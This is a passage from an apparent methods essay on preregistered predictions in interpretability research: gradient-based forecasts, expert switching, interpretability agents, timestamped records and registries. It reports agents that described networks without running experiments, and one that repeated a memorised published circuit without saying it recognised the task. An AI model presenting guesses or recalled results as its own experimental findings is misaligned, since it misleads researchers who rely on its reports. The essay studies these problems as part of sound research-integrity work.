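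After that, the author dropped the claim that usefulness for prediction decides what a model encodes, and kept only the claim about copying. The author counts two successes for the copying claim, the starting cell and the first request. But the starting cell result had suggested that claim, so only the first request tested it.

Li and Sreedhar predicted that adding sentences with girls' names followed by "she" would restore the lost rule, but no run recovered at any dose. The model saw about a third of the sentences after it had already lost the rule, which might have explained the failure. To test this, they wrote a dated amendment, moved the full dose to before that point, and predicted that the rule would now survive. It didn't in any of the three runs. In one run, the model followed the rule perfectly while the sentences lasted and lost it again when they stopped.

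Li and Sreedhar also tried to predict which rules would survive by comparing how often the training text supports each rule and its rival, but this failed too. One reason was that their counter recognised only single-token names, so it missed every girl's name on its list in the web text. A simpler count fits the results, but they don't present it as confirmed. They had already trained 18 models with reserved random seeds. Nobody has evaluated these models, and Li and Sreedhar plan to score two locked predictions on them once. This will test whether the outcomes repeat, but not whether the simpler count would work for other rules, because the models use the same texts and rules.

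Chen also tested a promising result on new data. The original mark-counting rule required the number of marks in the inactive passages as an input. After seeing the data, Chen found a version that didn't need this and scored 0.905. Chen then froze the new rule and ran it on 500 other features, where it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Searching for the rule had therefore inflated its score very little.

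Chen compared Jev, a commercial model that chooses between set answers, with GPT-4 at predicting a neuron's activity from a written explanation. After a pilot on 40 neurons, Chen fixed the test and the wording of three possible conclusions, then extended the comparison to 400. Jev did better on 256 of them, which met the bar for the conclusion "significantly higher". Even if the 400 included the pilot neurons and Jev did better on all 40, it would still have done better on 216 of the other 360, far more than luck would explain. Jev had this advantage on the planned measure, an ordinary correlation, but not on rank correlation.

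Nadaf mostly reinterpreted the failed predictions. Nadaf suggested that the models did well on capital letters and first letters because they had learned these tasks as patterns instead of step-by-step procedures. Nadaf also proposed, based on the logit-lens results, that function vectors carry instructions, not answers. In one follow-up check of this proposal, a small network trained to read answers from the activations found them in five of the ten cases where the lens had failed. The paper reports no new preregistered prediction for either explanation.

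Nadaf observed that steering worked best on tasks that a model could already partly do without examples, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.87 across tasks. Someone could easily turn this into a forecast by measuring that ability on new tasks and using it to predict how well steering will work.

Each narrower version of a prediction adds another chance of passing by luck, so the record should include the versions that failed.

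### Why the hit rates can't be compared

| Study | When the researchers locked the predictions | Held | Failed | Neither | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Before running any model | 0 | 12 | 0 | Proposed new explanations |
| The maze and server-log project | Before generating or downloading the data | 1 | 3 | 0 | Narrowed the hypothesis, then dropped its main claim |
| Li and Sreedhar | Before reading the data each one concerned | 22 | 12 | 8 unscoreable | Tested the timing of the dose and left the simpler count for reserved models |
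| Zhu, original study | In stages, before each experiment | 7 | 4 | 3 split | Locked new predictions based on reversed results |
| Chen | Before each planned analysis, some after a pilot | No overall count | No overall count | Several "not shown" or "not resolved" | Froze rules found afterwards and tested them on new features |

These figures don't show who understood their models best, because the predictions differ greatly in difficulty. Nadaf's ranges were 0.05 to 0.25 wide, so if accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about two of the 12 would land in range by luck. A forecast of only the sign of an effect can have a 50% chance of being right by luck. Nadaf scored zero for predicting the accuracies, but had a fairly good idea of which tasks were easier. Ranking the tasks by the middle of each predicted range gives a correlation of 0.74 with their actual order.

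Li and Sreedhar predicted that one of their control checks would fail at the highest dose of an edit. The check passed, which was good news because it made the other results at that dose usable, but they still counted the prediction as a failure. Another of their predictions missed its threshold by 0.008.

Predictions within a study also tend to succeed or fail together. All of Nadaf's averages were above their predicted ranges, which may reflect one or two mistaken assumptions rather than 12 separate errors. Li and Sreedhar made three successful predictions: removing all support for "she" would destroy the rule, the logit difference would then be negative, and larger edits would do more damage. If the first is true, the other two are much more likely.

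Finally, studies with poor results may never be published. Suppose many teams each preregister ten predictions, each with a 50% chance of being right, and publish only if at least seven succeed. About 17% of the teams would publish, and their average hit rate would be 74%, even though none of them could predict better than chance. The maze team raised a similar concern in 2023 when it asked readers not to treat the announcement as a sign that the experiments had worked. Selection can also favour failures, since a surprising failure may attract more readers than a routine success.

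Readers who answered the maze team's questionnaire all gave probabilities for the same statements, so none could score better by choosing easier questions.

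## Forecasts made by formulas and by AI agents

The readers who answered the maze team's questionnaire forecast by judgement. For many interventions, a formula can make the forecast instead, using numbers from inside the model and no information about what any component does. Suppose a formula that is usually close predicts an effect of −1.4 logits on some prompt. A result near −1.4 is then likely whether or not the researcher's explanation is true. By Bayes' rule, that result is little evidence for the explanation, even if the researcher also predicted −1.4.

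### A forecast from the gradient

The best-known formula of this kind is attribution patching. Researchers mostly use it to search for important components, because exact activation patching needs a separate run for each one. Write $a$ for a component's activation in the ordinary run and $a'$ for the activation that the patch would put in its place. The gradient $\nabla LD(a)$ lists how fast the logit difference changes as each number in $a$ changes slightly. The forecast is

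$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla LD(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

If the activation were the single number 4, its replacement were 1, and the logit difference rose by 0.5 per unit of activation, the forecast change in the logit difference would be 0.5 × (1 − 4) = −1.5. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every component.

This formula would do very well on the complete forecast for head 9.9 given earlier, because that ablation acts only on the direct path to the logits, where the only nonlinearity is a normalisation step. Anyone who computed the gradients on the 20 test prompts could predict the sign and size of each effect without a hypothesis about names, so the rule against seeing results on test prompts should cover gradients too. The researcher can compute them after locking the forecast and report the formula's error next to the forecast's.

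The comparison is somewhat unfair to the explanation, because the formula needs the model's activations on the test prompt, while someone who thinks that head 9.9 copies the unrepeated name can forecast from the text alone. An explanation can be worth having even if the formula is more accurate, but the best evidence for it comes from cases where its forecast is right and the formula's is wrong.

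The formula extends the initial slope in a straight line, so it fails when the slope changes, which is more likely for a large patch. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in measured effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the term

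$$\frac{1}{2}(a' - a)^{\top} H \,(a' - a)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Adding this term gives a second-order forecast. For large patches, they split the change into five steps and recomputed both terms at each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The outcome was the log-probability of the right token.

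| Model and task | Gradient only | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

The gradient is therefore a strong competitor on some tasks and a weak one on others. It can also be far off on a single component. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it underestimated the effect of head 4.11 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, although its true effect was the seventh largest.

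Researchers can make the formula more accurate without explaining the model's behavior. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the formula's error for a component often recurs from prompt to prompt. They measured some exact effects on calibration prompts and added each head's average past error to its later estimates. This cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for recalling facts, but raised it by 52% for identifying indirect objects in one Qwen model, perhaps because they had mostly measured heads whose estimates were already large. Researchers who use development prompts to set the size of a forecast should also use them to correct the formula, so that the comparison is fair.

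### When later layers switch experts

A gradient can mispredict the effect of even a very small patch if the model's response jumps. This happens in mixture-of-experts models, where many layers contain a large pool of small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Replacing one expert changes the input to later layers, whose routers may then pick different experts. The gradients on either side of such a switch don't include the jump, so adding more steps doesn't help.

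Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, forecast the effects of replacing experts in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions. Their measure was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its strongest rival in the ordinary run. They kept this pair fixed, since a change of rival would have added jumps of its own. Their forecast was

$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{\Delta}_{\text{second-order}} + S_{\text{natural}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

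The two $S$ terms come from an approximate copy of the model's response, built from router scores and expert outputs in the ordinary run. The later layers can switch to new experts in $S_{\text{natural}}$ but keep the original ones in $S_{\text{fixed}}$, so the difference between the terms estimates what the switching adds. Nothing in the formula was fitted to measured effects.

| Model | Questions | Forecast of no change | Five-step second-order forecast | With expert switching | Reduction from the five-step forecast |
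|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 | 60% |
| Qwen3.6 | SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0768 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 | 47% |
| Gemma 4 | SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.2757 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 | 22% |

The errors are in logits. The "no change" column is worth copying in other studies, because a forecast of zero takes no effort and has a low error whenever effects are small.

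Xu and colleagues also tested their explanation of the gradient's failure. If expert switching in later layers causes the errors, the five-step formula should become accurate when those layers have to keep their original experts. They locked forecasts with and without this constraint before running the real models. The constraint reduced the error from 0.0553 to 0.0002 logits in Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 in Gemma, while the effects themselves stayed over 90% as large on average. Xu and colleagues had therefore used a plain-language explanation, that later layers switch experts, to predict correctly where the formula would work and where it would fail.

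The method does not yet save compute. On Qwen, forecasting 32 interventions took about 112 seconds per question, while running all 32 took 2.3 seconds. The method's advantage also depends on high-precision arithmetic. In earlier measurements at the lower precision common in practice, it reduced the error on MMLU-Pro by only about 6% for Qwen and 14% for Gemma.

### An average of one logit

Other formulas are fitted to the results of earlier interventions. Erramilli used such formulas to forecast how far ablating a given combination of heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit would reduce the right name's lead, averaged over prompts. The combinations were drawn from 13 heads: the three Name Movers, their eight backups and the two Negative Name Movers. Erramilli fitted four formulas to 160 combinations and tested them on 320 new ones.

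| Formula | Error in the average drop (logits) | Average miss of the chosen ablation (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up a separate effect for each head | 0.486 | 1.016 |
| Uses the number of ablated heads in each group | 0.473 | 1.040 |
| Adds a term for Name Movers and Negative Name Movers together | 0.394 | 1.027 |
| Adds terms for all three pairs of groups | 0.395 | 1.015 |

Counting heads by group worked about as well as giving each head its own effect, which mildly supports the groups that Wang and colleagues proposed. Randomly assigned groups would be a good control. The pair terms helped because removing heads from one group changes what another group contributes. The backup heads were already evidence of this.

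The last column comes from a second task. Erramilli used each formula to choose, from a pool of 32 combinations, the one whose forecast drop was closest to a target such as one logit, then measured how far the actual drop was from the target on each prompt. The formula that best forecast averages was not reliably better than the simplest formula at this task. Its choices missed by 0.1% less, and the confidence interval easily included zero.

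Two prompts are enough to see why:

| Ablation | Drop on prompt 1 | Drop on prompt 2 | Average drop | Average distance from a target of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A formula that forecasts the average perfectly can't distinguish X from Y, although Y never does what the researcher wanted. In Erramilli's data, choosing by the true averages would have picked the best combination in only 3 of 30 cases. A signed forecast can have the same problem. "The average effect will be −1" can be true of a head that matters on every prompt and of one that matters a great deal on half of them, and the two heads probably need different explanations. The range for single prompts in the example forecast would distinguish them.

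Erramilli then fitted a formula to the average distance from the target instead of the average drop. In a first test, its choices missed the target by 22.6% less than those of a formula for average drops, but still by more than ablating nothing, which wasn't among the options. A follow-up on new prompts included that option and used only a one-logit target, which pilot results had favoured. The new formula missed by 18.5% less than the formula for average drops and by 10.9% less than ablating nothing. With a half-logit target, it missed by 46% more than ablating nothing.

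### Whether an explanation helps the forecaster

Besides comparing an explanation with a formula, researchers can give the same forecaster a task with and without the explanation and see whether the forecasts improve. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predictive Credit* for machine-learning experiments rather than model internals. In one study, a language model forecast how a planned change would affect a classifier's performance at predicting the activity of molecules in laboratory tests. The language model saw a description of the experiment either on its own, with an AI-written explanation of why the change should matter, or with an explanation written for another case.

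The average errors were 0.0206, 0.0204 and 0.0202 on a performance scale from 0 to 1, so neither explanation made a noticeable difference to accuracy. Both made the forecasts more consistent. Two forecasts of the same experiment differed by 0.0100 on average without an explanation, by 0.0036 with the right one and by 0.0041 with the borrowed one. The borrowed explanations came from nearly identical experiments, so it isn't surprising that they worked as well as the right ones. That similarity doesn't affect the comparison with no explanation. In a separate control, a true mechanism written by the researchers cut the error by 2.6 percentage points, so the forecaster could use a good explanation when it had one.

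When several forecasts agree after reading the same explanation, then, the agreement may come from the explanation's wording and say little about its truth.

### Agents that test their own hypotheses

AI agents can now run the whole cycle of interpretability research. In *Mechanist* (2026), one agent writes hypotheses, another tests them with a library of 32 methods, and a third checks the evidence. Agents that study a model only by talking to it provide another baseline. Barez and colleagues report that some current tools for reading activations did not clearly help interpretability agents.

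Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it what each component does. In each round, the agent read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and designed new experiments, averaging 4.5 rounds per component. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but so did those of a simpler system that read one fixed batch of results and answered once. The evaluation compared only final answers, so the agent's experiments did not count toward its score.

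The published answers were not always right either. One head in Pythia-160M had the label "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The paper's agent looks at a component, writes a hypothesis, and then writes a plan that names the intervention and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis. It runs the code only after writing the plan. This is close to a pre-registered prediction, although the agent also judges whether its hypothesis passed.

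| Model running the agent | Right role, from five options | Right description of the whole task | Code that ran | Soundness of test plans, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

Always answering with the most common role would score 44%. The three stronger models nearly always wrote hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing them. In one network, a layer recognises spam words one token at a time. An agent proposed that the layer combines information from earlier tokens, and planned to ablate one of the layer's neurons and look for a fall in performance. That fall would be just as likely if the layer handled each token separately, so a correct forecast would not support the agent's hypothesis.

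Khan and colleagues also let Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, work on 31 of the tasks without their procedure. It described 77% of them correctly, the same rate as their own agent. Yet it intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 tasks, and in four it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. An agent can therefore correctly describe what a network does without gathering evidence about how the network does it.

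Human raters judged AI-written descriptions of components in a Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers. They rated 8 of 10 descriptions correct for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's descriptions often misidentified signals that only correlated with the answer as causes of it.

Newer agents still do better at finding components than at predicting what those components will do. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on searching a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represents a concept. The researchers scored each choice on held-out texts, including hard negatives such as English passages about Portuguese. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at separating the concept from everything else, close to the 98.9 scored by features that experts chose. When the researchers steered the model with the chosen features,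 the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8.

### Scoring a hypothesis through an independent reader

An author who interprets their own hypothesis can always add a detail that makes it fit. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) did not let the author of a hypothesis interpret it. Their benchmark covers mechanisms from 14 scientific fields, not the internals of language models, but the method would apply to those too.

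1. The researchers take a mechanism from a published paper, turn it into equations, and use these to generate outcomes for the conditions in a real data set.
2. An agent studies part of the data and writes a hypothesis in ordinary language.
3. A separate language model reads only that hypothesis. For pairs of unseen conditions that differ in one factor, it gives probabilities that the outcome will decrease, stay the same or increase.
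4. A program compares these probabilities with the directions that the true mechanism produces.

The agent can't answer the questions itself, because it might use something it noticed in the data and never wrote down.

| Text given to the reader | Right direction, easy tasks | Right direction, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The true mechanism, with equations and numbers | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| The true mechanism in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
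| Best agent (GPT-5.6 Sol, with a library of scientific guidance) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| A hypothesis from another task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.8% |

Leaving the numbers out of a true explanation lowered its score by 9 points on easy tasks and 15 on hard ones. The remaining words were correct, but they didn't specify which of two opposing influences would be stronger under particular conditions. A hypothesis can therefore be true but too vague to produce a forecast, and its author usually won't notice, because they fill in the missing details without thinking.

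Xie and colleagues also used a logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors. A reader that gave each direction a probability of one third would score 1.10, where lower is better. On hard tasks, the best agent's hypotheses led to a score of 1.32, and every other agent did worse. Missing answers counted as blank ones, which accounts for some of this. With nothing to read, the reader scored about 2.0 on hard tasks, so it must quite often have given high probabilities to wrong directions when it should have been unsure. Any use of this method needs this blank condition to show how much the reader contributes.

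For head 9.9, the reader would get the hypothesis, the contrast tokens, the planned ablation and the four prompts from the section on hard negatives. Given the hypothesis "Head 9.9 helps GPT-2 small choose the right name", the reader could work out the sign of the ablation's effect when Alice or Bob gives the book, but would have to guess when Carol does. "Head 9.9 copies the unrepeated name and has no other preference between names" implies an effect near zero for that sentence. The two hypotheses would score the same on ordinary prompts, and only the hard negative would show that the first is too vague.

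### Memory and repetition

Indirect object identification would be a poor task for testing an AI agent's forecasts. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit, it listed the heads by number, including 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, and described their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. An agent that forecasts a fall in performance after ablating head 9.9 may be repeating a result from 2022. Reading the transcript wouldn't have revealed the problem, because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms.

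Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing the results with scrambled values. The agent's accuracy fell sharply once scrambled values made up more than 70% of the mix, so it wasn't working from memory alone. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it already had the answer in memory.

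Khan and colleagues left the indirect-object circuits out of their benchmark for this reason, and the paper describing their Llama circuit came out after the reported training cut-offs of the models they tested. But even where Claude didn't know a published circuit, it could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task. To check for this, researchers can ask the agent for a forecast before it has seen any activations. If that forecast is as good as the one it makes after its experiments, the experiments didn't improve it.

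Agents also make it easy to try again. Khan and colleagues' agent can propose up to three hypotheses for a component, and stops when one passes its own test. Each try is another chance to pass by luck, as with running 40 analyses of one question. Repeating whole runs creates the same problem. Haklay and colleagues tested how well agents had grouped similar heads. They swapped the heads' weights and measured how much the model's output changed. On the acronym circuit, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02 and the human experts' grouping scored 0.16. The agent's best run scored 0.30, so someone who kept only that run could report that the agent had beaten the experts.

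Researchers can easily discard an AI agent's wrong forecasts. Scoring every agent's forecast removes the advantage of doing this, as does picking one forecast by a fixed rule before anyone runs the intervention.

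## What a locked record proves

Signed forecasts, pass thresholds, and rules for picking one agent's forecast help only if readers can tell that they came before the results. Researchers therefore keep dated records of their plans, but some kinds of record require readers to take far more on trust than others.

### Hashes, commits and registries

The hash of a file changes completely if anyone alters a single character. *ContextEcho* (2026) comes with 15 planning documents and their hashes. Six of the copies prepared for anonymous review don't match their hashes, only because the researchers had replaced the line with the author's name. But as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out, a hash can prove that a document hasn't changed since someone hashed it, but can't prove when they hashed it.

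Git stores a date with every saved change, or commit, but users can set that date to anything. Nieder (2018) confirmed on Git's mailing list that this is intentional. A commit in a private repository is therefore the researcher's own account of the order of events. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) gives an unusually careful account. Of its 88 predictions, 83 were committed before the recorded run time, two were not, and three had no run time to compare. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), two sets of predictions were first committed together with their results, so the commits don't show which came first.

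A public commit is better evidence if the researcher uploads it before the run, because other people can copy it and the hosting service can log when it arrived. Uploading the whole history after the project ends doesn't provide this evidence, even though the commit dates look the same.

With an outside timestamp, readers don't have to trust the researcher's clock. Starling Lab describes two methods: OpenTimestamps, which uses the Bitcoin blockchain, and a signature from a trusted timestamping service. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps. For three of its steps, the Bitcoin block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only the study's own logs show that the plan came first.

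A registry stores the plan itself. On OSF, a widely used registry, nobody can add or replace files after submission, according to its help page *Registration Files*. Researchers can withdraw a registration, which deletes its contents, but *Withdraw a Registration* says the title, the contributors and any stated reason remain. OSF stopped accepting new projects on 16 November 2026, though it still supports registrations, according to the University of Manchester's *OSF changes*.

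| Record | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash alone | The file hasn't changed since someone hashed it | When that was |
| Private commit | The researcher's own account of the order | Whether the dates are real |
| Public commit, uploaded before the run | The file existed by the time someone copied it or the host logged it | Whether anyone kept a copy or log |
| Hash with an outside timestamp | The file existed by that time | Whether there are other timestamped files that nobody published |
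| Registry entry | The plan existed by that time and hasn't changed | Whether the researcher registered other versions |

### Runs that leave no trace

None of these records can show that the researcher hadn't already run the experiment. Suppose someone ablates head 9.9 at 2:00 and sees an effect of −1.5. If they register a forecast of −1.5 at 2:10 and repeat the ablation at 2:20, every timestamp is genuine and in the right order.

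This is a realistic worry because the runs are short and cheap. In a September 2026 study of model compression, two preregistered pilots ran and had verdicts within about 15 minutes. One complete round of tests in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) cost 0.30 yuan, or about four US cents.

A hash with an outside timestamp doesn't reveal what the file contains, so a researcher could also timestamp 32 files, one for each possible combination of signs for five prompts, then publish only the one that turned out to be right. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo.

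Run logs can help a little. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) argues that faking its order of events would mean fabricating hours of logs with millions of tokens. That argument is much weaker for an ablation that takes seconds. For *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), researchers searched the logs of 1,504 earlier AI sessions for the names of their two benchmarks and found only two mentions, both in requests to review an unrelated manuscript. Such a search would catch a forgotten pilot, but *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that researchers choose which logs to keep and share.

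A dated plan is therefore weak protection against fraud. It protects much better against self-deception, because a researcher who has written down a prediction of −1.5 can't later misremember having expected no effect. The plan is still worth having because most double dipping is accidental.

### A script that was never connected

For *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) had an AI agent test five ideas from physics for making language models smaller. The agent committed its predictions to Git before each pilot. The project also had a script to block a paper from being built or published unless a plan predated the results. In September 2026, Lu checked the project's settings and found that none of them ran the script, and there was no evidence that it had ever run. Lu concludes that the Git timestamp is "a record, not a gate", meaning that it shows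 when the predictions were committed but doesn't block a paper.

Connecting the script would not have fixed this. Its check for numerical claims found none in Lu's own manuscript, but it misread the "50K" in "50K tokens" as a temperature in kelvin. The script also compared the plan's date only with the final experiment's date, so a plan written after an unreported trial run would have passed.

Some studies have barriers that work, though each stops only a particular mistake. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), an automated check recomputes the plan's hash at every commit, which catches accidental edits. The analysis in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) stops if any script differs from its locked version. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) uses a check that fails if the methods appendix leaves out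 a registered procedure. Eftekharizadeh's code blocked reruns of a completed test. Anyone could get around these barriers by running a copy of the code elsewhere.

Researchers should test a barrier before they rely on it. Testing Lu's script would have meant giving it a plan dated after the results and checking that it stopped.

### What to write down

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, ICML 2026) proposes a preregistration template for behavioural experiments, such as economic games, in which language models are the participants. To show why the template is needed, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's estimates, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other settings. Depending on the combination, the estimates moved towards the number more strongly than is typical in people, did not change, or moved away from it.

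The template covers much of what an interpretability study needs, but it wasn't written for experiments inside a model:

| Item | Vaccaro's template | What an ablation study should add |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, or the checkpoint's hash and any compression | Tokenizer and numerical precision |
| Code | Whether and where the researcher will share it | The commit that will run, and library versions |
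| Prompts | Full text | The generator, its random seed, and the split between development and test |
| Settings | Temperature, token limits and retries | Component, position, type of ablation, and the prompts that supply replacement averages |
| Outcome | Main measure, statistical test and decision rule | Token numbers of both contrast tokens, order of subtraction, near-zero band and pass bar |
| Exclusions | What happens to refusals and unreadable answers | The minimum logit difference for keeping a prompt |
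| Stop rules | Rules for moving between stages | The model accuracy below which the run stops, and the number of runs allowed |
| Prior knowledge | Prompts and models tried in pilots, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | Heads, layers and doses tried, gradients computed, and published circuits |
| Deviations | What changed and why | Which intervention results the researcher had seen by then |

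Numerical precision matters because rounding error made up most of the interference that Zhu measured. The entry on prior knowledge matters most because it covers earlier runs, which timestamps can't show. A researcher can still lie about them, but can't leave the question out. Researchers filling in the template also state that data collection hasn't started.

The date of anything left out of the locked file is harder to prove. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on Norwegian law, published its plan 12 minutes before the first attempted run. Its list of models was in a separate file, committed privately ten seconds before that run and published later. AI agents had audited the plan earlier and found an exclusion rule that existed only as a recommendation and hypotheses that nobody could test without asking the author. Interpretability researchers could do a similar audit by asking a colleague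 or an AI agent to run the plan on development prompts without help.

The log of deviations should separate changes made before seeing results from those made after. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) lists 20 changes this way: 13 before the first live check, six after that check but before any results by group, and one after the analysis. When the timing is unclear, the researcher can make a weaker claim. The 19 earliest runs in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* predate its Git history, so the paper treats every conclusion from them as exploratory. *The Recall Trap* (2026) withdraws a draft's reference to a preregistration because no such document exists.

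Someone also has to compare the plan with the paper. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for this and cites data suggesting that editors and reviewers don't check preregistrations. Sometimes they can't check them fully. For example, *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) leaves out its commit identifiers to keep the authors anonymous during review, so nobody can check the timing until later.

### Testing on a model that doesn't exist yet

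One way to rule out an earlier run is to register the analysis before the model it will use is released. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose this for studies that use language models to label data. They suggest that researchers develop the procedure on current models, then register it with a precise rule for which future models are eligible. Researchers then run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

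Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated. The correct answer should have been no for all of them. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. They should have chosen the later day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a false result if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs. Then they checked whether the same combination also gave a false result on the next model.

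| Task | False results | Failed to carry over | 95% interval | Share of all valid results that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% | 24% |

The last column, counted from their published results, helps interpret the headline figure. On the food diaries, a combination that had misled one model misled the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% for all combinations, so tuning gave almost no lasting advantage. But many of these false results were probably noise. With 100 pairs, a result must reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two did, both from the same model. On the next model, neither combination reached 59% again, although one still met the 53% bar. On the peer reviews, a misleading combination misled the next model 26% of the time, more than twice the overall rate, so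 some of the tuning transferred.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven combinations that had given false results on the previous model, six did not do so on Grok. That agrees with the earlier figures, though seven cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

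Four of the six later models still gave a false result with at least one combination, so waiting for a new model isn't enough without the registration. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only about ten days for a new model.

The protocol is much harder to use for a claim about a particular head or layer, because the next model may have no counterpart with the same number. The researcher would have to register a search procedure, such as "rank all heads by their attention to the unrepeated name on 200 development prompts, and test the top one". The experiment would then test whether the procedure finds name-copying heads in new models, so a failure wouldn't refute the original claim about GPT-2 small.

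A failure could also reflect a real difference between models. Lu registered a signed prediction about how attention weakens with distance between tokens, and the sign reversed between model families of the same size. The eligible models would also need downloadable weights, since researchers can't ablate heads through an ordinary chat interface. This requirement would rule out most of the models Thomas and colleagues tested and probably lengthen the wait.

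If the claim is only about GPT-2 small, the researcher can register the prompt generator and take its random seed from a public number that doesn't exist yet, such as a future lottery draw. Nobody can then choose favourable prompts, but the researcher could still have run the generator with other seeds beforehand and seen the typical effect. The test would be stronger if an independent person wrote new templates after the registration.

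### One form before training, another before testing

Registration had reached machine learning before these proposals. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-part form. Before training any model, researchers complete the first part, which covers the question, the outcome, the data and the measure of success. Before opening the test data, they complete the second, which records the final model, any changes to the first part, and whether they have already accessed the test data.

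In one study, six PhD students used the preregistration form in a task to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to commit to an exact plan instead of a list of options. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept the original method because of the form. When asked what they would do if the test accuracy was disappointing, three of the six described steps that would reuse the test data, including two who had said they saw benefits in preregistration.

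The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the form improves results. It does show that people can fill in a registration without understanding that the test data should be used only once. Evidence from psychology is more encouraging. Vaccaro cites comparisons in which preregistered studies reported smaller effects and more null results, but Hofman and colleagues point out that the people who preregister may already be more careful.

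The two-part form would suit interpretability. A researcher could complete the first part before ranking any heads, and the second after choosing head 9.9 but before opening the test prompts. A reader could then see whether the hypothesis had changed during the search.

### Objections and replies

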